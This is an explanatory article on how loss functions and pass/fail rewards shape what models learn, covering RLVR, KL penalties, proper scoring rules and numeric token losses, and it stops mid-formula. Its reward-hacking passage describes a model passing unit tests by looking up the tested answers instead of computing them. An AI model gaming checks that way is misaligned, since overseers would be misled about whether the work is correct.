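# Graded losses and pass/fail rewards: how the training signal shapes what a model learns

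## Two kinds of training feedback

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and coding assistants, has billions of them. Training starts with weights that do the job badly and changes them in small steps, each based on feedback about how the model's output compares with what its designers wanted.

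Training feedback can be a penalty that grows with the distance between the output and the truth. For example, a model that forecasts 18 degrees on a day that reaches 21 is penalized for an error of three degrees. Feedback can also be pass/fail, based on whether a program compiled or an answer matched the key. Many current language models get both kinds, at different stages. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a common sequence in which a model learns to predict text, then imitates good answers, then learns from human preferences, and finally trains on pass/fail feedback in subjects such as mathematics and programming. Which kind works better depends on the task, and experiments comparing them have produced conflicting results.

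### Learning from a loss

A loss function combines a prediction and the truth into a single number, and training adjusts the model's weights to reduce that number. In *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning*, Terven, Cordova-Esparza and colleagues (2025) distinguish it from a performance metric, which evaluates the model after training and need not use the same formula. Of the properties they list for a loss, the most relevant here are that it should fall as the prediction approaches the truth and that it should have a derivative with respect to the weights.

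The gradient of a loss is a list with one entry per weight. Each entry is the rate at which the loss rises when that weight rises slightly, so its sign shows which way to change the weight to reduce the loss. Training repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights.

Suppose a model with one weight, w, predicts 6 × w when the correct answer is 42. With w = 5, the prediction is 30 and the squared error is (30 − 42)² = 144. The derivative with respect to w is 2 × (30 − 42) × 6 = −144, so increasing w lowers the loss. A step of 0.01 times the gradient moves w to 6.44, the prediction to 38.64 and the squared error to about 11.3. A few more steps bring w close to 7. The derivative gives both a direction and a size for each change, so there is no need to try out other answers.

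Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, 0.1 gives 2.30, and 0.01 gives 4.61. The loss for next-token training is the sum of these values over every position in a huge collection of text.

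Suppose the true next token is "42", and the model gives it a probability of 0.2, with 0.7 on "41" and 0.1 on "7". One step of training pushes the model's internal score for "42" up in proportion to 0.8, the difference between its probability and 1, and pushes the scores for "41" and "7" down in proportion to 0.7 and 0.1. So training corrects the score of every candidate, and raises the right one even if the model would hardly ever have chosen it.

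Cross-entropy is a graded signal, meaning feedback that can take many values, but it depends only on the probability the model gives the true token, not on how close the wrong tokens are to it. If the true token is "42" and the model gives it a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61 whether the remaining 0.8 goes to "41" or to "7". The formula treats tokens as labels with no order, which is harmless for most words but a drawback for numbers, and some researchers have designed special losses for digits.

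### Learning from a verdict

Training by imitation requires examples to imitate, but for many tasks there is no single right text, or nobody has written it down. A programming problem, for example, has many correct solutions, and it is often easier to test a program than to write one. In such cases the designers can use reinforcement learning, in which they let the model produce its own outputs, check them, and train it on the results.

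It comes with some vocabulary. The policy is the model seen as a probability distribution over the outputs it may produce for a prompt. A rollout is one complete output sampled from the policy during training. A verifier is a program or model that checks an output and returns a verdict or score. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, boil the many published algorithms down to one loop:

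1. Sample some prompts.
2. Have the model generate several responses to each.
3. Have an outside source, human or automatic, label the responses good or bad.
4. Fine-tune the model on the prompts, responses and labels.

After many rounds, the outputs that scored well have become more likely. Different formulas can turn scores into weight changes (the best known for language models is GRPO, group relative policy optimization), but when the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, they all raise some increasing function of the probability of a correct output.

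In Lambert's example, the prompt asks for the sum of all primes below 20. The model writes out its working and puts the final answer in a marked box. A short text-matching rule extracts the answer, and the reward is 1 if it equals 77. The working does not affect the reward. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard set-up, in which every token of a response gets the same reward. So if a solution contains two errors that cancel out, every step gets the full reward, including the steps with the errors.

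Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on the verdicts a verifier gives its outputs. The name comes from *Tülu 3* (2024), a paper on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Lambert, who worked on it, recalls that the team first had "ground truth" in the name. That term did not quite fit, because a unit test can check a program without a correct program to compare it with. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the usual domains as mathematics, code with tests, formal proofs, factual questions that can be checked against a database, and games with a winner.

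Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing what the designers wanted the reward to measure. When the reward comes from a learned model of human preferences, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) reports that this can produce text that scores highly but reads badly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says RLVR removes that kind of error and leaves one failure, outputs that pass the check without being correct. This exception is bigger than it sounds. Lambert's coding example asks for a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number and tests it at n = 0, 1 and 10. A function that looked up those three answers in a table would pass every test without computing any Fibonacci numbers.

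One common guard is the KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's distribution away from that of the starting model. Training then maximises

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(new probability ÷ old probability) over the policy's own outputs, and β is a number that the designers choose. Say the starting model answers "42" a quarter of the time and gives one particular wrong answer otherwise, and training lifts the right answer to 90%. The divergence is then about 0.95. With β = 0.1 the policy pays 0.095 for a gain of 0.65 in expected reward, so the move is well worth making. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a last-resort hedge, and this seems right: it limits how far the policy can go in exploiting a faulty reward,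 and the reward stays faulty. Many teams that train reasoning models now leave it out. Lambert names Magistral and Skywork OR-1 among the examples, and gives as reasons the longer training runs and rewards that are harder to over-optimise.

Pass@k measures the probability that at least one of k sampled outputs is correct. Zhu and colleagues use the standard estimate, which takes n sampled outputs to a problem, c of them correct, and computes 1 − C(n−c, k) ÷ C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of possible sets of k outputs that contain no correct output. With 8 outputs and 2 of them correct, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is about 0.79. Training can raise a model's pass@1 but lower its pass@k for large k if it makes the model more reliable on problems it could already solve and stops it from producing the rare correct outputs on the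 others.

### One question, three ways to score it

Take a question whose answer is 42, and three outputs: 41, 7 and 42.

| Output | Squared error (0 is best) | Exact match (1 is a pass) | Within 2 of the answer (1 is a pass) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 1225 | 0 | 0 |
| 42 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the correct answer is 42, squared error penalizes an answer of 41 slightly and an answer of 7 heavily. Exact match grades both as failures. A pass/fail reward with a tolerance wide enough to accept 41 grades it the same as 42.

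Which of the three columns is correct depends on what the number represents. If 42 is an estimate of a river's width in metres, 41 is a fine answer, and exact match discards useful information. If 42 is the answer to six times seven, 41 is wrong, and giving it nearly full credit rewards the model for approximating when it should be exact.

The signal in the tolerance column depends on distance, but it is still binary because it has only two possible values. Lambert's toy thermostat earns 1 when the room is within two degrees of a 70°F target and 0 otherwise, so a room at 67°F and a room at 40°F both score 0. Anything that learns from this reward alone gets no information that 67°F was closer to the target.

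### Three differences that often go under one name

People tend to describe all this as supervised learning against reinforcement learning. That label bundles together three differences that can come apart.

**Graded or binary.** Binary feedback can take only two values, while graded feedback can take more. The reward in RLVR is usually binary and depends on whether the output matches a reference answer, as *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) notes. But "verifiable" only means that a check exists, so the reward can also be graded. *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* (2025) defines the reward as any value from 0 to 1, and *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (2025) allows partial credit, a reward between fail and pass for an output that meets some of the requirements.

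**Differentiable or only sampled.** This distinction concerns how the feedback reaches the weights. In the one-weight model above, a small change in w moves the prediction smoothly, so the squared error has a derivative with respect to w. A language model that writes "41" as text samples its tokens from a probability distribution. A small change in its weights changes the probability of sampling "41", but does not shift the answer it has already written from 41 towards 42. Squared error can still score that answer, but it then serves as a reward, and the model has to learn from a sample of scored outputs.

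Davis and Recht show algebraically that the update uses only the reward's value at each sampled output, not its derivative, so the verifier can be a compiler, a proof checker or a person. This is also why pass/fail scores are usually paired with sampling. Even when the output is a number that varies smoothly, a pass/fail score is flat on both sides of its threshold, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and doesn't indicate how to change the weights.

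If the correct answer is "42", cross-entropy training on it directly raises the probability that the model assigns to "42". If the model is instead rewarded for an exact match and writes "7", it receives only a zero, even though the verifier may well have "42" stored. A pass/fail verdict carries at most one bit of information, whereas naming one answer out of a million equally likely ones carries about twenty bits.

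Davis and Recht describe an odd way to do ordinary supervised learning, which is to sample outputs from the model until one equals the reference answer and then train on that output. The update is the same as training on the reference directly. But if the model produces the answer once in a thousand tries, getting that update takes a thousand rollouts on average, and if the model never produces the answer, the update never happens. Davis and Recht conclude that, however sophisticated the algorithm, either the model or the engineer has to be able to come up with correct answers.

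Laid side by side, some common signals look like this:

| Signal | Values | How it reaches the weights | Names the right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error on a numerical output | Graded | Derivative | Yes |
| Cross-entropy on the next token | Graded, in the true token's probability | Derivative | Yes |
| Exact match on a written answer | Binary | Sampling | No |
| Share of unit tests that a program passes | Graded | Sampling | No |
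| Squared error as a penalty on a written answer | Graded | Sampling | No |

An experiment that replaces cross-entropy with exact match changes every property being compared at once, so it can't show whether grading caused any difference in the results. Replacing "all tests pass" with "share of tests passed" changes only the number of values the reward can take, so it gives much better evidence on whether partial credit helps.

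### The order of decisions

Someone choosing a training signal, or judging one already chosen, does best to start by asking whether the user wants exactly 42 or a good estimate, and if an estimate, which kind of error is worse. The next step is to find a loss or reward that favours that target. It then has to be checked against the particular model, since exact match gives only zeros on a question the model never gets right, and the model learns nothing from them. The scoring needs an audit too, because a verifier may reject "42.0" or "forty-two", and it may accept an answer it shouldn't. The last step is to test the trained model on new problems, using measures other than the one it was trained on.

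## Deciding what the model should output: the best answer under each penalty

The best answer to six times seven is 42 under both squared error and exact match. When the truth is uncertain, the best answers can differ. The model has to give one output for a situation that could turn out in several ways, and each penalty weights the possible misses differently.

Suppose a model has to predict how many minutes late a train will be. Given everything the model can observe, the delay is 10 minutes with probability 0.4, 20 minutes with probability 0.35 and 90 minutes with probability 0.25. Assume the model has learned these probabilities exactly and only has to choose an output. An output's expected penalty is its average penalty over the three delays, weighted by their probabilities. The best answer is the output with the lowest expected penalty, and training pushes the model towards it whether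 or not the designers intended it.

### When the output is a single number

Under squared error, the expected penalty for answering x is 0.4(x − 10)² + 0.35(x − 20)² + 0.25(x − 90)². Its derivative simplifies to 2(x − 33.5), which is negative below 33.5 and positive above it. The best answer is therefore 33.5, the mean of the three delays, even though no train in the example is 33.5 minutes late. The same algebra works for any distribution with a finite variance, because the derivative is always twice the gap between the answer and the mean.

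Under absolute error, raising the answer by a minute adds a minute of error if the truth lies below the answer and removes a minute if it lies above. If the answer is between 10 and 20, the truth lies below it with probability 0.4 and above it with probability 0.6, so raising the answer reduces the expected error. If the answer is between 20 and 90, those probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, so raising it increases the expected error. The best answer is therefore 20, the median, and it would still be 20 if the longest delay were 900 minutes.

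Quantile loss, also called pinball loss, penalizes underestimates and overestimates at different rates. With a setting α between 0 and 1, the penalty is α for each minute of underestimate and 1 − α for each minute of overestimate. For a passenger with a flight to catch, a minute of underestimate might be nine times as bad as a minute of overestimate, so α = 0.9. Between 20 and 90, raising the answer by a minute adds 0.1 × 0.75 to the expected penalty and removes 0.9 × 0.25, a net reduction of 0.15. Above 90, raising the answer only increases the penalty, so the best answer is 90, the 90% quantile. In general, the expected penalty stops falling where the probability that the truth is at or below the answer reaches α. With α = 0.5, that is the median again. In this example, the best answer jumps from 20 to 90 as α passes 0.75, where underestimates are penalized three times as heavily as overestimates.

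Under an exact-match check, the best answer is the most likely value, 10, which passes 40% of the time. With a tolerance of 5 minutes, the best answer is 15, which passes 75% of the time because it is accepted whether the delay is 10 or 20, although no train is ever 15 minutes late. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, gives the general rule that, with a tolerance of c, the best answer is the midpoint of whichever interval of length 2c holds the most probability. A small change in the tolerance can sharply lower the best pass rate. At 4.9 minutes, no answer would cover both 10 and 20, and the best pass rate would drop to 40%.

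The table gives the expected penalty or pass rate of five answers. Each of them is the best under one of the measures.

| Answer | Squared error | Absolute error | Quantile loss, α = 0.9 | Exact match, pass rate | Within 5, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1635 | 23.5 | 21.15 | **40%** | 40% |
| 15 | 1425 | 22.5 | 18.65 | 0% | **75%** |
| 20 | 1265 | **21.5** | 16.15 | 35% | 35% |
| 33.5 | **1082.75** | 28.25 | 14.13 | 0% | 0% |
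| 90 | 4275 | 56.5 | **5.65** | 25% | 25% |

A penalty that combines two of these has its own best answer, which may not lie between the best answers for the two. Huber loss, for example, is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, and researchers often describe it as a compromise between squared and absolute error. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) treats its best answer as a separate quantity, with the median and the mean as limiting cases. If the loss becomes linear at an error of 10 minutes, the best answer for the train is 18, which is below both the median and the mean.

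### Scoring a forecast by the wrong penalty

Gneiting simulates three forecasters of a volatile daily asset price to show how badly a mismatch can mislead. The statistician knows the process that generates the price and always forecasts its true mean for the day. The optimist always forecasts 5 and the pessimist always forecasts 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the statistician has the lowest average squared error, at 5.07, against 22.73 for the optimist and 7.61 for the pessimist. The pessimist has the lowest average absolute error, at 0.96, just below the statistician's 0.97. The optimist does best when error is measured as a fraction of the forecast.

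The statistician loses on those other scores because the mean is the wrong answer for them. The price has a skewed distribution whose median is less than half its mean, so the mean is a poor choice under absolute error. Another forecaster with the same knowledge, who reports the best answer for each score, gets an absolute error of 0.86 and beats everyone.

The pessimist also wins on absolute percentage error, by a factor of about eighteen. This measure divides the error by the true value, so a low guess can never miss by more than 100%, while a high guess can miss by any amount. For the train, the best answer under this measure is 10, with an expected error of about 40%, compared with 59% for an answer of 20. In three of the four surveys of business forecasters that Gneiting lists, between 44% and 52% of respondents used this measure, though presumably few of them wanted systematically low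 forecasts.

Gneiting's remedy is to tell the forecaster either the penalty or the quantity wanted. If the forecaster is told the quantity, the forecast should be scored with a penalty whose best answer is that quantity, which Gneiting calls a consistent penalty. Many penalties may be consistent for the same quantity. Squared error has the mean as its best answer, and so does y/x − log(y/x) − 1 for positive quantities, where x is the answer and y the truth. The two penalties rank answers that miss the mean differently, so the choice between them matters for any model that can't hit the mean every time.

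Some quantities have no consistent penalty. Gneiting proves this for conditional value-at-risk, a popular risk measure in finance that averages the outcomes in the worst tail of a distribution. If a quantity has a consistent penalty and takes the same value in two situations, it must also take that value in any random mixture of the two. Conditional value-at-risk can fail this condition. A designer who wants it has to get it indirectly, for instance by having the model predict the whole distribution and computing the average from that.

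### When the output is a whole distribution

The model can output a probability for each of the three delays instead of choosing one. Under log loss, which is cross-entropy applied to the actual delay rather than to the next token, the best output is the true set of probabilities, 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25.

To see why, write q for the true probabilities and p for the stated ones. Stating p instead of q raises the expected penalty by the sum of q × ln(q/p), which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For every positive number t, ln t is at most t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = p/q shows that the sum of q × ln(p/q) is at most the sum of p − q, which is zero because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. The extra penalty is the negative of the sum of q × ln(p/q), so it is never negative, and it is zero only when p equals q. In the example, stating the true probabilities gives an expected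 log loss of 1.08, and stating 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 raises it to 1.47.

A stated distribution is more useful than any single answer because you can calculate the mean, median, quantiles and most likely value from it. Someone catching a flight and someone planning a picnic can therefore use the same forecast, even if they need different answers from it.

A proper scoring rule scores stated probabilities so that stating the true ones gives the best expected score. It is strictly proper if no other probabilities do equally well. The standard reference is *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005; journal version 2007). Log loss and the Brier score are both strictly proper. The Brier score is the sum of squared differences between the stated probabilities and the outcome, which is coded as 1 for what happened and 0 for everything else.

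The general theory has a simple picture behind it. Take a yes/no event, such as a delay of 90 minutes, and let G(p) be the expected score of a forecaster who truthfully states p. Gneiting and Raftery show that every regular proper rule has the form

score if it happens = G(p) + (1 − p)G′(p)

score if it does not = G(p) − pG′(p)

where G is a convex curve, one that bends upward, and G′ is its slope. Now suppose that the true probability is q and the forecaster states p. The expected score works out as G(p) + (q − p)G′(p), which is the height at q of the straight line that touches the curve at p. A convex curve never dips below such a line, so stating q itself is always at least as good. For the Brier score of a single probability, G(p) = −p(1 − p). If the true probability of a 90-minute delay is 0.25, stating 0.25 has an expected score of −0.1875 and stating 0.5 has −0.25. *Proper scoring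 rules for estimation* (2025) traces this result from McCarthy, who characterized the rules for a finite number of outcomes in 1956, to Gneiting and Raftery's general version half a century later.

Exact match can also score a stated distribution, by giving a point if its most likely value occurs. Gneiting and Raftery classify this rule as proper but not strictly proper. Any distribution in which 10 is the most likely value earns the same expected score, whether it gives 10 a probability of 0.98 or 0.4.

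The linear score is the probability a forecast gave to whatever occurs, and it isn't proper. Honest probabilities for the train earn 0.4² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 0.345 on average, while putting everything on 10 earns 0.4. Gneiting and Raftery tested the score on 16,015 forecasts of sea-level pressure in the Pacific Northwest. Each forecast came from five runs of a weather model, and the runs were too similar. The typical error of their average was 3.30 millibars, but their typical spread was only 2.13. Gneiting and Raftery turned each set of runs into a bell curve and searched for the width that gave the best average score. Under four proper scores, the best width was between 1.62 and 2.41 times the spread of the runs. It was only 0.05 times the spread under the linear score, and 0.02 times under a score that counts the probability within one millibar of the truth, so using either one would have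 made overconfident forecasts nearly certain.

### Why a sampled reward favours one output

Suppose now that the model writes its answer as text and learns from a reward, as in RLVR. If it writes each answer as often as that answer is correct, it writes "10" 40% of the time, "20" 35% of the time and "90" 25% of the time. Under exact match, this policy passes 34.5% of the time, while a policy that always writes "10" passes 40% of the time. The linear score gave the same two numbers because the expected reward of a sampled answer has the same formula.

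In general, let R(y) be the average reward for output y over the possible truths, and π(y) the probability that the policy produces y. The expected reward is the sum of π(y) × R(y), which is linear in the policy's probabilities. This sum is a weighted average of fixed rewards, and the policy sets only the weights. A weighted average can't exceed its largest number, so the policy can maximize expected reward by always producing an output with the highest average reward. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) gives this proof for the choice of a single token. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) notes that the best policy is unique when all the average rewards differ. If several outputs tie for the highest average reward, any split of probability among them is equally good.

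The argument also holds for graded rewards, which can change the best output but still let a policy do best by always giving one fixed answer. If the penalty is the absolute distance between the sampled answer and the truth, the policy that matches the true probabilities has an expected penalty of 31.05, while the policy that always answers 20 has an expected penalty of 21.5. With squared distance, the matching policy has an expected penalty of 2165.5, exactly twice that of always answering 33.5. Gneiting and Raftery likewise note that when a forecast is scored by the average squared distance between draws from it and the truth, the best forecast puts all its probability on the mean.

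Log loss avoids this because it is curved. Doubling the probability of the outcome that occurs reduces the loss by 0.69, whether the probability goes from 0.01 to 0.02 or from 0.4 to 0.8. Each percentage point taken from an unlikely outcome therefore raises the loss on that outcome by more than the previous one did, whereas under a linear reward every percentage point is worth the same.

A distance-based score can have this kind of curvature too. The continuous ranked probability score, which weather forecasters use, is the average distance between a draw from the stated distribution and the truth, minus half the average distance between two independent draws. The true probabilities score 31.05 − 15.525 = 15.525. For a forecast of 20 with certainty, the second term is zero and the score is 21.5. Lower is better, so stating the true probabilities scores better than the certain forecast. Computing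 the second term requires the distribution itself or several draws from it, so a reward that scores one rollout at a time does not include it.

A KL penalty also makes the objective curved. The best policy then gives each output a probability proportional to its starting probability × exp(R(y)/β). If the starting model gives the three delays a third each and the reward is exact match, then with β = 0.1 the best policy puts about 55% of its probability on 10, 33% on 20 and 12% on 90. With β = 0.01, it puts more than 99% on 10. The remaining spread depends on the starting model and β, and we have no reason to expect it to match the true probabilities.

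Another option is to draw several outputs and score only the best one. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a case with several equally likely reward functions, each with a different best output. With two or more draws, the best policy divides its probability equally among those outputs. For two draws on the train example, the same calculation gives a policy that outputs "10" about 47% of the time, "20" 39% and "90" 14%. At least one of the two draws is then right 57% of the time, compared with 40% for a policy that always outputs "10".

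The linearity result describes the optimum, and a training run may stop well short of it, but the result gives one reason why training on sampled rewards can reduce the variety of a model's outputs. A model at the optimum can still express uncertainty honestly if its single favoured output states the probabilities. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses this by adding to the reward a Brier score for the model's stated confidence.

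### Why classifiers do not train on the number of errors

A classifier chooses between labels, and we can judge it by counting its mistakes. Suppose it predicts whether a train will be more than 15 minutes late by computing a score and answering yes if the score is positive. If the train is that late, scores of −2 and −1.9 both count as one error. The error count, like any pass/fail measure, therefore has a gradient of zero almost everywhere and can't guide training. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, note that finding the fewest errors directly is also computationally intractable for many types of classifier.

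So designers train on a substitute for the pass/fail loss, such as hinge loss or logistic loss. Both depend on the margin, which is label × score, where the true label is +1 for yes and −1 for no. The margin is positive when the classifier is right. Hinge loss is 1 − margin when the margin is below 1, and zero otherwise. Logistic loss is ln(1 + exp(−margin)), which is cross-entropy for two labels.

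| Margin | Error count | Hinge loss | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 3 | 2.13 |
| −0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |

Hinge loss and cross-entropy both fall steadily as a wrong score moves towards zero, so they have a useful gradient where the error count has none. They are also convex, so if a classifier's score is linear in its weights, training can't get stuck in a local minimum worse than the global one. Terven and colleagues accordingly list both as losses and accuracy as a metric.

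Training could reach a low substitute loss and still leave the error rate high. Bartlett and colleagues identified the condition that rules this out, which they call classification calibration. It requires that, for each input where one label is more likely than the other, only scores that point to the more likely label can achieve the lowest expected loss. Driving the substitute loss to its minimum is guaranteed to drive the error rate to its minimum if and only if the loss meets this condition.

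If a convex loss slopes downward at a margin of zero, the best score favors the more likely answer. At a score of zero, the slope of the expected loss is the loss's own slope × (2η − 1), where η is the probability of yes. When yes is more likely, the slope of the expected loss is negative, so raising the score above zero reduces the expected loss. Hinge and logistic loss both meet this condition.

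The theorem also gives a rate of exchange. Each loss has a function ψ such that

ψ(error rate − lowest possible error rate) ≤ substitute loss − lowest possible substitute loss

For hinge loss, ψ(t) = t, so a classifier within 0.02 of the lowest possible hinge loss is within two percentage points of the lowest possible error rate. AdaBoost uses exponential loss, exp(−margin), for which ψ(t) = 1 − √(1 − t²). Being within 0.005 of the lowest possible exponential loss guarantees only that the error rate is within about ten percentage points of the lowest possible.

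"Lowest possible" here means the lowest that any function of the input could achieve. A simple classifier, such as a straight line through complicated data, may never get near that minimum, in which case the inequality guarantees little. The line with the lowest hinge loss may make more errors than some other line. The theorem also applies only when there are two labels and every error carries the same penalty. *Convex Calibration Dimension for Multiclass Loss Matrices* (Ramaswamy and Agarwal, 2014) extends calibration to many labels and to errors with different penalties, as when predicting 10 minutes is a worse mistake for a 90-minute delay than for a 20-minute one.

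Hinge and logistic loss both lead to the more likely label, but only the logistic score can be converted back into a probability. If the train is more than 15 minutes late with probability 0.6, the best score under logistic loss is ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, which converts back to 0.6. The best score under hinge loss is 1, and it would still be 1 if the probability were 0.95. Logistic loss is therefore the better choice for a designer who may later need to know how likely the delay is.

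## Training a model to predict numbers

A language model writes a number as one or more tokens, often one per digit. Suppose the correct digit is 5. One model gives 5 a probability of 0.6 and 4 a probability of 0.4. Another also gives 5 a probability of 0.6 but gives the remaining 0.4 to 9. Both have a cross-entropy of 0.51, because it depends only on the probability given to the correct digit. But if the models sample their answers, the first is off by 0.4 on average and the second by 1.6.

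Researchers have worked on this mismatch since at least *Numeracy for Language Models* (2018). The distance between a finished answer and the correct number can serve as a reinforcement-learning reward, but training doesn't require sampling answers when the data contain the correct number. Each digit token has a known value, so designers can compute a penalty from the probabilities the model assigns to the ten digits and differentiate it like any other loss.

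### Adding distance to cross-entropy

Number token loss (NTL), which Zausinger, Pennig and colleagues (2024), in *Regress, Don’t Guess*, propose, comes in two versions. Write y for the true digit and p(v) for the model's probability of digit v. The first version squares the gap between y and the model's average digit:

(y − Σ p(v) × v)²

In the example the average digits are 4.6 and 6.6, so the penalties are 0.16 and 2.56. The weakness is that errors on opposite sides cancel. If the truth is 4 and the model puts half its probability on 0 and half on 8, the average is exactly 4 and the penalty is zero. The second version, which Zausinger and colleagues prefer, averages the distances instead:

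Σ p(v) × |v − y|

This is a Wasserstein distance, the amount of probability in the wrong place multiplied by how far it has to move. In the example, it is 0.4 for the 4 and 1.6 for the 9, and it is zero only when all the probability is on the true digit. Training adds 0.3 times this penalty to cross-entropy. Under cross-entropy alone, the downward push on the wrong digit's score is proportional to 0.4 for either digit. With the penalty, it becomes 0.47 for the 4 and 0.69 for the 9.

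On a large set of generated mathematics questions, the second version raised a 220-million-parameter T5 model's share of exact answers from 64% to 75%, and from 37% to 43% on questions harder than the training ones. A 3-billion-parameter T5 model's score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, rose from 13.5% to 17.7%. GPT-2 models improved much less on multiplication. The largest GPT-2 model's average percentage error fell from 0.43 to 0.40, and from 0.83 to 0.82 on longer numbers.

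Some of the benefit comes from the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. T5 normally has tokens for some multi-digit numbers, but Zausinger and colleagues switched it to one token per digit. In a smaller arithmetic experiment, the model answered 5% of the harder questions correctly with the original tokens and plain cross-entropy, 9% with digit tokens and plain cross-entropy, and 10% with digit tokens and NTL. Most of that improvement therefore came from the change of tokens.

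Another approach is to spread the target over nearby values. *Teaching Metric Distance to Discrete Autoregressive Language Models* (Chung, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives each digit v a share proportional to exp(−(v − y)²), where y is the true digit. For a true digit of 5, the soft target is 56% on 5, 21% on each of 4 and 6, and 1% on each of 3 and 7. The paper's discretized distance loss is cross-entropy plus 0.1 times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between this target and the model's distribution.

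The gains shrink as the training data grows. On a robot-arm benchmark, the loss raised accuracy from 49.6% to 53.9% with about 1,000 training examples and from 88.5% to 89.5% with 100,000. For image generation, where the loss uses the distance between image tokens, the larger model's error score fell only from 3.08 to 3.04. The biggest gain was for a language model that grades other models' answers from 0 to 20. Its accuracy at picking the better answer rose from 75.3% to 85.3%. Chung and colleagues call the method robust to the weight on the new term, but doubling the weight to 0.2 cut the grading model's accuracy to 77.8%. They also say their results come from single or limited runs.

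### What the penalties do to uncertainty

Suppose the model can't know the digit, which is 2 with probability 0.6 and 8 with probability 0.4. Cross-entropy is lowest at exactly those probabilities. The second version of NTL is linear in the model's probabilities, so by itself it pushes the model to put all the probability on the median, 2, just as a sampled reward does. When it is added to cross-entropy with a weight of 0.3, the combined loss is lowest at 68% for 2 and 32% for 8, and more data would not correct this error. The squared version doesn't have this problem, because the true probabilities already give the right average.

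A soft target causes the opposite error. Even when the digit is certainly 5, the combined loss of Chung and colleagues is lowest when the model gives 5 a probability of 96%. The model still writes 5 if it always picks its most probable digit, but if it samples, it writes something else one time in 25.

In *DEL*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) measured both effects as entropy, which is zero when a model is certain of its digit. Entropy was about 0.1 with plain cross-entropy, much lower with NTL, and above 1 with the soft target. At the weight Chung and colleagues use, the formula's optimum for a 5 has an entropy of about 0.2, so the rerun may have given the soft target more influence than its designers intended.

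The smooth MMD loss distorts neither way. MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the difference between two distributions. Zuo, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment*, start from the errors r(v), which are p(v) − 1 for the true digit and p(v) for every other digit. The main penalty sums over all pairs of digits:

Σ K(u, v) × r(u) × r(v), where K(u, v) = exp(−(u − v)²/8)

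K measures how similar two digits are, and is 1 for a digit paired with itself, 0.88 for neighbours and 0.14 for digits four apart. In the example with 0.4 on 4, the errors are −0.4 on 5 and 0.4 on 4. The penalty is 0.16 + 0.16 − 2 × 0.88 × 0.16, or about 0.04, because the two errors nearly cancel. With 0.4 on 9 instead, the errors hardly cancel and the penalty is 0.28. A second term, half the sum of K(u, v) × (r(u) − r(v))², penalizes errors that differ sharply between neighbouring digits.

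Both terms are quadratic in the model's probabilities, and their expected value is lowest when those probabilities match the true ones, so the loss is a proper scoring rule. If K were 1 for identical digits and 0 for different ones, the main term would be the Brier score.

Zuo and colleagues compared the losses on four text models and four that also take images as input. The table shows how much NTL changed the text models' accuracy, in percentage points, relative to plain cross-entropy. SVAMP is another set of word problems.

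| Model | Integers with their own token | GSM8K | SVAMP | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 0 to 9 | +0.9 | +3.4 | +1.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0 to 9 | +1.2 | −8.8 | +0.2 |
| SmolLM3, 3B | 0 to 999 | −3.7 | −5.3 | −1.9 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 0 to 999 | −7.6 | −4.7 | −3.0 |

NTL helped in five of six comparisons on models with digit tokens and hurt in all six on models with tokens up to 999. The models differ in other ways too, but Zausinger and colleagues had warned of this problem with larger tokens. A wrong digit token is at most 9 away from the correct one, but a wrong larger token can be hundreds away, so even a little probability on it can dominate the loss. They recommend using digit tokens or compressing the distances. The MMD penalty levels off as distance grows, which may be why smooth MMD improved all twelve results, by 1.3 to 4.1 points.

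Smooth MMD raised accuracy on photographs of clocks by 9 to 28 points, depending on the model. It raised accuracy on questions about charts by only 0.05 to 1.6 points, and Zuo and colleagues suspect that the difficulty there is in reading the chart. The clock task also shows that accuracy can fall while average error improves. A different soft-target loss lowered one model's accuracy from 46% to 38% but cut its average error from 87 minutes to 55.

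### How much of the gain comes from distance

Digit entropy loss, which Zheng and colleagues propose, leaves distance out. Its penalty is

Σ p(v) × b(v)

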